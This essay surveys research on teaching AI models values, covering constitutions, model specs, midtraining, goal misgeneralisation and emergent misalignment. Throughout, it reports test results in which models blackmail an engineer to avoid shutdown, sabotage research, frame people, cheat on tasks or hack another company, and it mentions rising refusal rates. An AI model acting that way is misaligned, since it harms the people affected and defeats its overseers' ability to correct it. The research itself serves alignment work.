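Turing wanted to do most of his teaching in language, because a sentence carries far more information than a reward or a punishment. In 2022 Anthropic applied a similar idea to language models with Constitutional AI, a method that starts with a short list of written principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response (Fortune, 2026). The model answers a request, criticises its answer using a principle and rewrites it, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. The model then uses the principles to compare pairs of answers, and its choices replace human comparisons in training a reward model. People still judged which answers were more helpful, but to make the model less harmful they supplied little more than the list.

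OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024) teaches a model to reason about a written policy before it answers. The developer shows a model the policy, collects answers whose reasoning applies it well, and then fine-tunes on those answers with the policy removed, so the model has to learn to recall it. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, with scores from another model that can see the policy.

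A model can learn a policy without learning what the policy is for. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a constitution that gives reasons for most of what it asks, because it had come to believe that a model needs reasons to judge unfamiliar situations well. It also worries about what unexplained rules might teach a model. For example, if Claude always had to recommend professional help when people discussed their emotions, even when this didn't help them, it might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. Anthropic keeps a few absolute rules for the most dangerous cases, since rules make a model more predictable and harder to manipulate, but it tries to explain those too.

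OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), OpenAI says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The news site Infobae, in *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), gives an example from the Model Spec. A model helping someone compare job offers can take into account that she once said she wanted predictable hours, as long as it tells her it is doing this and lets her correct it.

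The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that OpenAI's five values are still rules of action, while Anthropic puts more emphasis on character, and that the gap between the companies may have widened. OpenAI admits, as Anthropic does, that its models don't yet fully live up to its Model Spec. The update came after an OpenAI agent hacked another company, Hugging Face, during testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026).

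### Good conduct, with and without good reasons

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes did harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of its models. Most of the fine-tuning experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and three tests that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model's misalignment rate, the share of test runs in which it did so, initially averaged 22%.

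The researchers first tried demonstrations. They had Claude generate many dilemmas much like those in the tests, then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the AI never gave in to the temptation. This lowered the misalignment rate only to 15%.

Next they had the model write the transcripts with an extra instruction to think carefully about the role of AI, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They deleted this instruction before training and again kept only transcripts in which the AI resisted. Training on these reduced the rate to about 3%. The new transcripts had therefore prevented about six-sevenths of the bad outcomes, compared with about a third for the plain demonstrations.

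Two of the transcripts show the difference. In the one from the plain set, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats could sabotage a rival system. It spends most of its answer weighing safety against speed, and says briefly that sabotage would compromise its integrity. In the one from the new set, an AI could alter the performance data people are using to judge it. It explains that this would be falsification, agrees that the comparison is unfair, and decides to object through the proper channels.

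Explaining reasons may help because the same behavior can have different causes. An AI that doesn't blackmail anyone may think blackmail is wrong, but it may also have missed the opportunity or expected the threat to fail.

However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of reasons. The extra instruction also told the model to be open and defer to people, so the new transcripts may have shown better conduct as well as better explanations of it.

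### Advice on other people's dilemmas

A model trained on dilemmas so close to the tests may learn only how to behave in that kind of dilemma. Kutasov and colleagues therefore looked for training material as unlike the tests as possible. The best they found was a set of conversations in which the user has the dilemma and the AI gives advice.

In one of these, a user in charge of cybersecurity for a power grid wants to let automated defences act more freely. Staff must approve any measure that affects more than 10% of the network, and attackers are exploiting the delay. The rule dates from 2019, when an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to choose a new threshold on its own. It asks whether anyone has fixed what went wrong in 2019 and suggests automating only measures that are easy to reverse.

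Three million tokens of such advice brought the misalignment rate down to about 1%. The researchers had needed about 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the tests, 28 times as much, to get the rate that low. Three million tokens is about 2.25 million words, or what a child hears in five months at 15,000 words a day. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated check for misbehaviour, although nothing in its training had shown an AI facing a temptation of its own.

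Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the conversations as well as learning from them. The process had six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into sections.
2. Invent situations in which a user needs help with a difficult and fairly serious problem.
3. Draft the user's message.
4. Review the draft and improve it, for instance by removing details that a real user would leave out.
5. Write a first answer, under a temporary instruction to follow the constitution.
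6. Reread the whole conversation next to the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrite the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

The researchers then left out one step at a time to see which ones mattered. The misalignment rate was 2% without step 4, which is within the margin of error, and 19% without step 6.

Nearly all of the benefit therefore depended on the final rewriting, since giving the dilemma to the user only lowered the rate from 22% to 19% by itself. The rewriting could change Claude's advice as well as its reasons, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasons either. It does show that the quality of the answers mattered much more than their number. It is less clear why the model learned so little from the answers in step 5, since Claude was also told to follow the constitution when writing them.

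### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that the misbehaviour came from pretraining. Anthropic's safety training had mostly used ordinary conversations, so in an unfamiliar role the model may have fallen back on what it had learned about AI from science fiction. In the sabotage test, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

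They tried to correct this by training pretrained models on more text of the same general kind. Claude wrote blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about its constitution, and stories about AIs that behave admirably. Many of the stories narrate what the character is thinking, such as when it sets a boundary or copes with criticism. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. After this and some general fine-tuning, the blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents and stories. These rates are not comparable with the 22%, because they cover only blackmail and come from models trained differently.

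Teaching in this way takes a lot of text. Even with over 300 million tokens, a hundred times as many as the advice contained, the blackmail rate was 25%, though it was still falling as the researchers added more.

Models learned the content of the constitution better from documents than from the same material rewritten as questions and answers. Kutasov and colleagues think this is because conversations mainly teach a model how to use what it already knows, an explanation close to the superficial alignment hypothesis.

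### One set of cheeses, two values

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether explanations change what a model learns from examples. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, the model trained on AI-written documents that discuss its model specification. It then trained on examples of the intended behaviour.

In their simplest experiment, they wrote two specifications with the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but different reasons for them. In one, the preferred cheeses were better because they were affordable, and in the other because they were American. They midtrained one copy of a small Llama model on each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The copy that had learned the affordability reason then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion.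 The other copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

Both values predict the same cheeses, so the conversations gave no evidence for one over the other, just as good behaviour under supervision could not distinguish Ada from Bo. The documents make one value more likely before the models see the conversations. Models trained on the documents alone applied the value less consistently, although this reasoning by itself implies that the conversations should make no difference. The conversations may have taught the models to act on a value that they otherwise only knew about.

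Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem. They wrote a specification that draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence and explains, among other things, why fear of being replaced can distort a model's judgement. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations. In the tests, the model worked as a company's email agent, came across information that the company might replace it, and had a chance to prevent this by doing harm. Training on both the documents and the examples reduced the misalignment rate from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, training on examples that included written reasoning, as in the first stage of deliberative alignment, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%.

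They varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach a similar misalignment rate. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer when the examples contained only answers, and 10 times fewer when they also contained reasoning. This last advantage disappeared with enough examples, because both methods came so close to zero misalignment that the test could no longer distinguish them.

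The 40-fold saving in examples is much smaller if we count all the text the model trains on. If each example has 500 tokens, which is a guess, 80,000 examples contain 40 million tokens, while 2,000 examples plus the documents contain 42 million, so the method would save no text. It would still be useful if good examples were hard to produce, or if one set of documents prepared a model for many lessons.

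### Rules or reasons?

Li and colleagues also compared three specifications built on the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, and the second also explained the values behind each one. The third left out the explanations and instead split each rule into many detailed ones, until it was as long as the second. Both longer specifications led to less misalignment than the short one, so much of the benefit may come from saying more about each rule, whether or not the added text gives reasons.

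Explanations had a clearer advantage against one particular fault, in which a model reinterprets its own rules to justify doing harm.

| Specification | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with more detailed rules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

A later experiment found no such advantage. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b five rules in three versions. One version gave no reason for the rules, another gave only the reason that the constitution assigned them, and the third gave a real motive, which was that the rules served American interests. In that version, for instance, the model was to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

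The three models differed little in honesty or misconduct after this training. The researchers then rewarded them for breaking the rules, for example by answering harmful requests written as maths problems. All three became about equally harmful and were equally likely to argue that the rule against harm did not apply. When asked about using stolen credit cards without being noticed, the model given no reasons concluded that this was crime but not violence, while the model given patriotic reasons concluded that the user only wanted an analysis.

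The two studies may disagree because they gave models different kinds of reasons. Li's explanations covered the purpose of each rule, which helps a model decide what the rule covers. Being told, as in Khursheed and colleagues' study, that harm would damage America's reputation does little to help a model decide whether a request is harmful. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model on each constitution, so they could have missed a modest effect. Even so, their result is evidence against the idea that giving any reason is better than giving none.

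### A few contrary examples

Every example in the cheese experiment fitted the intended value, but real training data is rarely so consistent. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a few examples contradict the intended value.

The models act as clerks who assign trading crews to voyages in an invented world. A clerk can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter that shares the work fairly among qualified crews. The researchers trained a large model on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both policies lead to the same choice. When the policies later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the clerk picks the cheapest crew against the charter, the model followed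 the charter only 13% of the time.

The 2% figure makes the lesson seem more fragile than it was, because the other 98% of the examples fitted both policies equally well and so gave the charter no support. If we treat the model's choices as its odds on each policy, those odds went from 9 to 1 for the charter to about 7 to 1 against it. That is a factor of about 60 over 164 examples, so each example had to shift the odds by only about 2.5%. When all the examples clearly favoured the charter, the model learned to follow the rules they covered almost perfectly. The result is still a warning to developers, because their training data may often reward a model for completing a task at the expense of some principle.

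Explanations were also a poor substitute for examples. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples covered only five of the charter's seven rules. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the large model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gain was smaller when the researchers removed worked examples of those two rules from the documents and left only descriptions.

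How well these lessons survive further training is also uncertain. Baines and colleagues cite March 2026 work by OpenAI researchers in which the effects of midtraining tended to disappear once a model was trained to reason. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of their midtraining survived reinforcement learning and that the two kinds of training reinforced each other. But they had chosen reinforcement learning that was itself meant to make the model less harmful, so it trained the model in the same direction as the documents.

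### Reciting is not adopting

The clerks that had switched to the cheapest crews still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. In a related experiment, a model quoted phrases from the charter while reasoning, used them to narrow down the crews, and then chose the cheapest one anyway. Someone who tested these models only by talking to them would have thought the lesson had worked. *Self-CTRL* (2026) reports that language models often fail to follow principles they have stated.

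Kutasov and colleagues checked whether their models had only memorised the constitution. Models that remembered it better also tended to give better answers to open questions and to commit blackmail less often, which suggests they had learned more than the words. But the models answered "what does Claude think" differently from "what do you think". A model that had fully adopted the character would have answered both the same way. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model Anthropic had trained with these methods.

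That model didn't misbehave in any of the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee its safety, because their tests cover a limited number of situations, and later models have still misbehaved in working roles. They also don't expect explanations to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

### Who pays for the explanations?

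People wrote very little of the text in these experiments. Claude wrote the 2.25 million words of advice from a constitution and some instructions about what makes a good conversation. A person writing 500 careful words an hour would need 4,500 hours, or more than two years of full-time work, to write that much.

A newly pretrained model would have written much worse advice. Claude could write good advice because Anthropic had already trained it to follow instructions and behave well, partly with human judgements. InstructGPT needed roughly 200,000 or more comparisons for a much simpler version of that training. A fair count of the human effort behind the advice would include a share of this earlier work, but that share becomes small if the same model helps teach many lessons.

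Claude Sonnet 4 was both teacher and pupil, so the advice can't have contained much moral knowledge that the model lacked. The model sometimes chose blackmail in the tests, but it could explain why such acts are wrong when it had time to revise its answer and could consult the constitution. The training seems mainly to have made it use what it knew in situations where it previously hadn't.

Developers may eventually be able to skip some of this training. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to train models to reason about written principles in general, so that a developer can add a new principle to a model's instructions without retraining it. The trained models' answers won 67% to 87% of comparisons with those of models that had only been told to reflect on the principles, including on principles that were not part of their training. Adding a principle would then take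 people little more time than writing it down.

Even so, the written principles added something that the earlier human judgements had not. Kutasov and colleagues also tried using their existing reward model, which had learned from such judgements, to choose training transcripts from the 10,000 or so available. This worked even less well than keeping only those in which the AI behaved correctly, probably because the reward model was a poor judge of how an AI should act in such dilemmas.

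## Do values learned in some situations carry over to others?

Lessons about conduct often carry over to situations that the training didn't include, though not always as the teacher intended. Models trained only to write insecure code have recommended crimes, and a model rewarded for good conduct in conversations about health cheated less on programming tasks. Researchers can predict to some extent which lessons will carry over, but even their best predictions are still weak.

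### Many rules fit the same examples

Suppose ten yes-or-no features matter to a moral situation, such as whether someone made a promise and whether anyone could get hurt. They can combine into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different situations. A pupil who has learned the right verdict for 1,000 of these still has to work out the other 24. Each of those has two possible verdicts, so 2²⁴ different rules, or about 17 million, fit everything he has learned.

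All of those rules agree on the 1,000 cases. For every rule that fits,

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(rule),

so the pupil's prior, meaning what he expected before the lessons, decides how he will treat the other 24 cases. This is also why documents about affordability or America could change what models learned from identical conversations about cheese.

A neural network's prior comes from its design, its training method and, in a language model, its pretraining. Networks tend to favour simple rules, but a rule that is simple for a network may not be the one its teachers intended.

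### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. In training, the character always started on the left, with the coin at the far right. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The program still avoided the enemies skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

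In goal misgeneralisation, a learner's skills carry over to a new situation but its goal doesn't. This can be worse than ordinary incompetence, because a capable program with the wrong goal can use its abilities to do harm.

The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earned the same points on every training level, so the rewards couldn't distinguish the two goals. Langosco and colleagues expect a learner to settle on a substitute goal when it is easier to learn than the real one or offers more frequent signs of progress.

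The program still picked up many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a program trained in the same way got the coin on 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline program, and this small advantage may have come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, the 59.1% could have been mistaken for partial success in teaching the program to seek coins. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the program's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. If so, the program had never learned to detect coins, rather than detecting them and ignoring them.

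Small changes to the training levels remedied this. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly on just 2% of training levels, the program became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the program to cope with coins anywhere. A few examples can have such a large effect when the rest fit both rules, which is also why Baines's clerks turned against their charter when only 2% of their examples were contrary to it.

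A teacher should therefore look for cases in which the intended rule and the alternatives would lead to different choices, but first has to think of the alternatives. Langosco and colleagues also trained a program to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had established whether colour or shape mattered, and a teacher could easily have overlooked the question.

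In another game, the program earned points only for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was always useful. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the program often gathered all of them, more than it needed, before opening the remaining chests.

### How bad conduct spreads

Language models bring much more prior knowledge to training than a program that has only played one game, and what they learn can carry over in stranger ways. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

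Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley's model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 fixed in advance. When Betley's team trained a model on similar code requested for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, which suggested that the apparent intention behind the code was what spread.

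Researchers at OpenAI then found the effect in many other subjects. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers to each. Models trained on the incorrect answers became broadly misaligned, while those trained on the correct ones did not. For instance, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery and counterfeiting when asked how to make money quickly.

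Models again became misaligned in other areas when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward incorrect answers, even though a score carries far less information than a written answer. They infer that general misconduct is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. In a model trained on insecure code, further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment.

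### A villain or a local habit?

The most popular explanation is that fine-tuning brings out a bad character that the model learned in pretraining. Insecure code handed over without a warning suggests a malicious author, who would also give bad advice about money. Marks and colleagues apply this selection account to the Assistant.

Wang and colleagues found direct evidence for this inside the models, in a pattern of internal activity they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar patterns to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers based on the same content did.

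Nadaf extracted a similar pattern from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful training. Blocking it throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow lesson, so there was nothing to spread. Adding the pattern to the untouched model is a better test, and it produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

Nadaf's results also cast some doubt on the role of intention. This smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5–8.0% of the time after training on the same code presented as educational.

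Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the change is more local than a switch to an evil character. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 questions was from the harmful training examples. The closer a question was, the worse the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The average correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. This figure came from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, so predictions for single questions are probably less accurate. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, similarly found that a model's activity before the harmful training could predict how well it would behave afterwards.

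Models that were merely told to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind, which is evidence against a complete change of character. The misalignment also fell by about half on average when Li, Dai and colleagues changed only the format of the content, rewriting bad advice as computer code or insecure code as advice.

The two explanations may be compatible. Fine-tuning could strengthen a bad character mainly in situations that resemble the training, much as shard theory describes human values as influences that act in certain contexts. If so, a model that behaves well in situations far from its training examples may still be unsafe.

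### One score can hide the fault

Models differ greatly in how easily bad conduct spreads. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets and tested them for eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out test questions on the subject of the training. Models trained on harmless answers to the same requests barely changed.

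Each change received a score from 0, meaning no change, to 1, meaning the model now always misbehaves. The averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Size made no clear difference. The two newest models changed the least, but the near-zero result for Qwen3.8 may mean only that the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual network untouched. Ministral lost some general ability, so part of its high score may reflect mistakes rather than misbehavior.

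Most earlier studies used Betley's eight questions, which often fail to detect the harmful effects of fine-tuning. Across the eight models, training on insecure code produced almost no misaligned answers to those questions, but discrimination rose by 0.18 on the new scale. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley's questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misconduct. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

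### Does good conduct spread too?

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether values learned in some situations carry over to others. They described 15 good traits, such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write difficult conversations in 12 fields that called for these traits. They then replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning with these conversations and rewarded the model for showing the traits. A comparison model received the same amount of training without the conversations.

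The model with the extra lessons did better on 44 of 53 tests that other people had designed or that OpenAI already used. Its scores were an average of 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the decline was statistically significant on three.

Another model received its special lessons only in conversations about health. It did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On a test of whether models cheat when a programming task is impossible, its score rose from 0.14 to 0.40, where 1 is best. A model whose lessons excluded health and science also improved on health tests.

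The improvement depended on what the researchers rewarded. The model improved significantly on seven of ten representative tests when they rewarded the traits, but on none when they used the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness instead.

Some of the improvement came from caution. The model with the lessons refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases in which neither model refused, the model with the lessons still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It may also have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them, but that can't easily explain all of its success, because it also did better on 14 of 16 tests based on real users' conversations.

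Training in good conduct also gave some protection against later harmful training. After training on harmful medical advice, a model with the good-conduct training lost 0.07 points on general alignment questions, while an earlier version lost 0.46. However, the earlier version had not gone through any of this reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning may explain part of the difference.

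These results show that good conduct learned in one subject can carry over to others. They provide less evidence about whether a model that learns one value, such as punctuality, also learns others, such as kindness, because the rewards covered good conduct in general, even in the conversations about health.

### Predicting which values move together

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, directly studied how training a model on one value affects its other values. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and respecting a user's choices. They trained separate copies of four models on each of 49 values, using two training methods, and tested every copy on all 66.

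The tests were 11,188 situations in which two values conflict. Suppose a model acts on value B in a share *a* of its tests before training on value A, and in a share *a*′ afterwards. The effect of A on B is

(*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*) if the share rises, and (*a*′ − *a*) / *a* if it falls.

If training on honesty raised a model's respect for users' choices from 40% to 55%, the effect would be 0.15/0.60 = 0.25. If it lowered that respect from 40% to 30%, the effect would be −0.10/0.40 = −0.25.

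Training on one value also had large side effects on others. In one set of experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on a value had an average effect of 0.33 on that value and 0.18, up or down, on each of the others. Some of these side effects were harmful. In the worst case, the model's support for a value that the training didn't target fell by 0.79, a loss of nearly four-fifths. Liu and colleagues also cite work in which training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and less accurate.

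They then tried to predict these effects before training. Comparing written descriptions of the values was almost useless, with a correlation of 0.05 between predicted and actual effects. This may be because values with similar descriptions can require opposite behavior. For example, the list includes both admitting uncertainty and avoiding needless hedging. Both concern confidence, but a model that learned one too well could get worse at the other.

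Comparing the models' internal activity worked better. For each value, the researchers had a model write responses that supported it and responses that opposed it, and measured the average difference in activity. If two values produced similar differences, training on one tended to strengthen the other. The best methods of this kind reached a correlation of 0.45 with the real effects of training. Any method that assumes two values affect each other equally could reach at most 0.89, because the real effects are sometimes unequal.

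Squaring these correlations suggests that the method explains roughly 20% of the variation in the rankings, out of a possible 79%. The method could help a developer decide which side effects to check first, but it isn't accurate enough to replace the checks.

The method also leaves out some of the values that matter most, those concerned with extreme risks, such as not endangering humanity. Liu and colleagues excluded them because models often refused to write examples of the opposite. They also kept only values that show up in a single exchange, so the results may not apply to a model working alone for hours.

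Similarity between values may also affect how firmly a model holds them. Liu and colleagues trained models on 64 sets of six values, then inserted a reply that contradicted one of the model's values into a conversation and asked the model to continue. Models trained on sets whose values produced similar internal activity were more likely to return to their values (correlation of 0.43). A developer who wants a model to hold values that are very different from each other may therefore have to train it for longer or accept that it will be easier to draw away from them.

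### Does competence carry over further than values?

Some researchers expect advanced AI to keep its skills but lose its goals, as CoinRun's program did. Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts a "sharp left turn", when AI systems begin to work well in areas far beyond their training and can reshape the world as humans have. He expects that their good conduct won't carry over with their abilities. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument. Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, argues instead that values will carry over further than abilities. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* reviews his essay alongside Soares's.

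| | Competence carries over further | Values carry over further |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting mistakes | The world corrects false beliefs, since a badly designed bridge falls down, but it doesn't correct bad aims. | Judging a result is easier than achieving it, so people and models can notice bad results and correct them. |
| Finding the right answer | A few general ways of reasoning work almost everywhere, while many different aims do equally well in training. | Human values are simple to represent, and a model learns them from text before it learns to act. |
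| Facing something new | A machine can become highly capable in areas where nobody has tested its aims. | A machine can recognise a good outcome in a new area before it is able to bring one about. |

A bad aim doesn't make a machine's predictions fail, as the pessimists say, but people can correct it during training, as the randomly placed coins and the 200 harmless examples show. They first have to notice the problem, and Domingues's results show how easily a standard test can miss it. Other people's reactions also correct bad conduct, but a learner like Bo learns from them only to avoid getting caught.

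CoinRun supports the claim that many aims can fit the same training. But if its program had no concept of a coin, it is a poor guide to language models, which can distinguish a protective lie from a humiliating one early in pretraining. That ability is good support for Millidge's claim that values are simple to represent. The drawback, as emergent misalignment shows, is that models seem to represent villains just as readily, and training on a few thousand examples can be enough to make a model behave like one.

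Domingues's experiments suggest that training can also worsen a model's conduct more easily than its ability. In six of the eight models, average scores for knowledge, mathematics and following instructions changed by less than two percentage points, but four of those six became clearly more misaligned. The comparison is somewhat unfair because most of the training was meant to make the models behave badly, not to make them less able. In Jagadeesh's experiment, conduct and ability improved together.

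Millidge's point about judging helps the optimists least, because a machine can judge well and still act badly. According to *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, optimists say that a machine with a robust motive to be obedient or helpful can apply it in many situations, while pessimists question whether the machine has that motive. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* likewise argues that the main danger is not a machine that misunderstands what its supervisors want.

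Both sides also appeal to evolution. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but they came to care about food and love, and now use their intelligence to build contraceptives as well as rockets. Pope replies in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that human abilities jumped suddenly for reasons specific to evolution. Genes couldn't pass on what people learned during their lives, so progress sped up enormously once culture could. AI developers already keep what a model has learned and build on it, so he sees no reason to expect the same jump in AI.

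The experiments support the optimists' view that good conduct can spread far and the pessimists' view that training can easily change it. They don't test Soares's prediction directly, because people could still assess most of what these models did. A closer test would be to teach a model good conduct using only problems it can already solve, then train only its abilities until it can solve much harder ones, and check whether the good conduct carries over to those.

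## Can machines master narrow moral tasks quickly while lacking human breadth?

Machines can learn a narrow moral task within days. In 2021 Delphi, a program from the Allen Institute for AI, learned to predict Americans' verdicts on everyday behaviour with 92.8% accuracy after about 72 hours of training. Later language models seem broader, since they can discuss moral problems from more professions and cultures than any one person knows. But a model that gives good advice in conversation may still help a client hide a payment when it works on his files, and its behaviour in one job is a poor predictor of its behaviour in another.

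### Why AlphaZero needed only hours

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), learned chess by playing against itself, starting with random moves and knowing only the rules. According to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025), it played better than any human after about 4 hours and 20 million games. The version that beat Stockfish, then the best chess program, had trained for about 9 hours and 44 million games. It examined 80,000 positions a second while Stockfish examined 70 million, so it must have been much better at choosing which ones to examine.

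Much the same happened in Go, a harder game for computers. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours of self-play to overtake the original AlphaGo, whose best-known version had trained for several months. During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard corner openings that human players study, beginners' openings first and advanced ones later.

The training takes so few hours only because computers play so fast. Someone who played one game of chess an hour, day and night, would need about 2,300 years to play 20 million games.

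Chess suits this kind of learning because the rules determine who has won, the program receives the result at the end of every game, and it can always play another. A win, draw or loss carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, so 20 million games could supply up to 32 million bits without a human teacher. That is about 2,600 times what a child could get from 12,000 bare corrections about harming others.

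Suppose a hospital wants a program to decide who gets the next liver. (UAB Reporter cites organ allocation as a decision where people should want proof of a model's moral competence first.) Tess would gain the most years of life, Omar will die this month without the liver, and Petra has waited longest. Each comes first by one reasonable standard. If the hospital chooses years gained, a program might learn to predict that number better than any doctor. But the hospital would have answered the moral question itself before training began, much as Samuel told his checkers program that having more pieces was good.

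Feedback is also slow, because it takes years to find out how long a patient lives after a transplant. The records show only what happened to the person who received the liver, not what would have happened if it had gone to someone else.

Practice is the hardest condition to meet. A hospital that did 200 transplants a year would need 100,000 years to produce 20 million results, and nobody would let a program start by choosing at random, as AlphaZero did. A simulator could provide the practice, but its designers would have to decide what counts as a good allocation, and the program would learn their answer. It would not learn to recognize when that answer had gone out of date. Wiener thought a learner needs to draw on a much larger past to make that judgement.

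### Delphi's 1.7 million judgements

Researchers can meet all three conditions by changing the task. If a program only has to predict what people would say about a case, the right answer is already on record, checking the program's answer against it takes no time, and the program can go through the examples repeatedly.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained Delphi this way on 1.7 million judgements, mostly from white, educated Americans. People made fewer separate decisions than that, because the researchers generated some examples by rewording others. For instance, they turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into a false statement that it is rude.

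Delphi reached most of its final accuracy with a small fraction of its training examples. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports 86.9% accuracy with about 1,700 examples, a thousandth of the total, and 93.2% with all of them. A thousand times as much data only roughly halved the error rate. Delphi did well with so few examples because it was built on a pretrained language model that had also been trained to answer common-sense questions.

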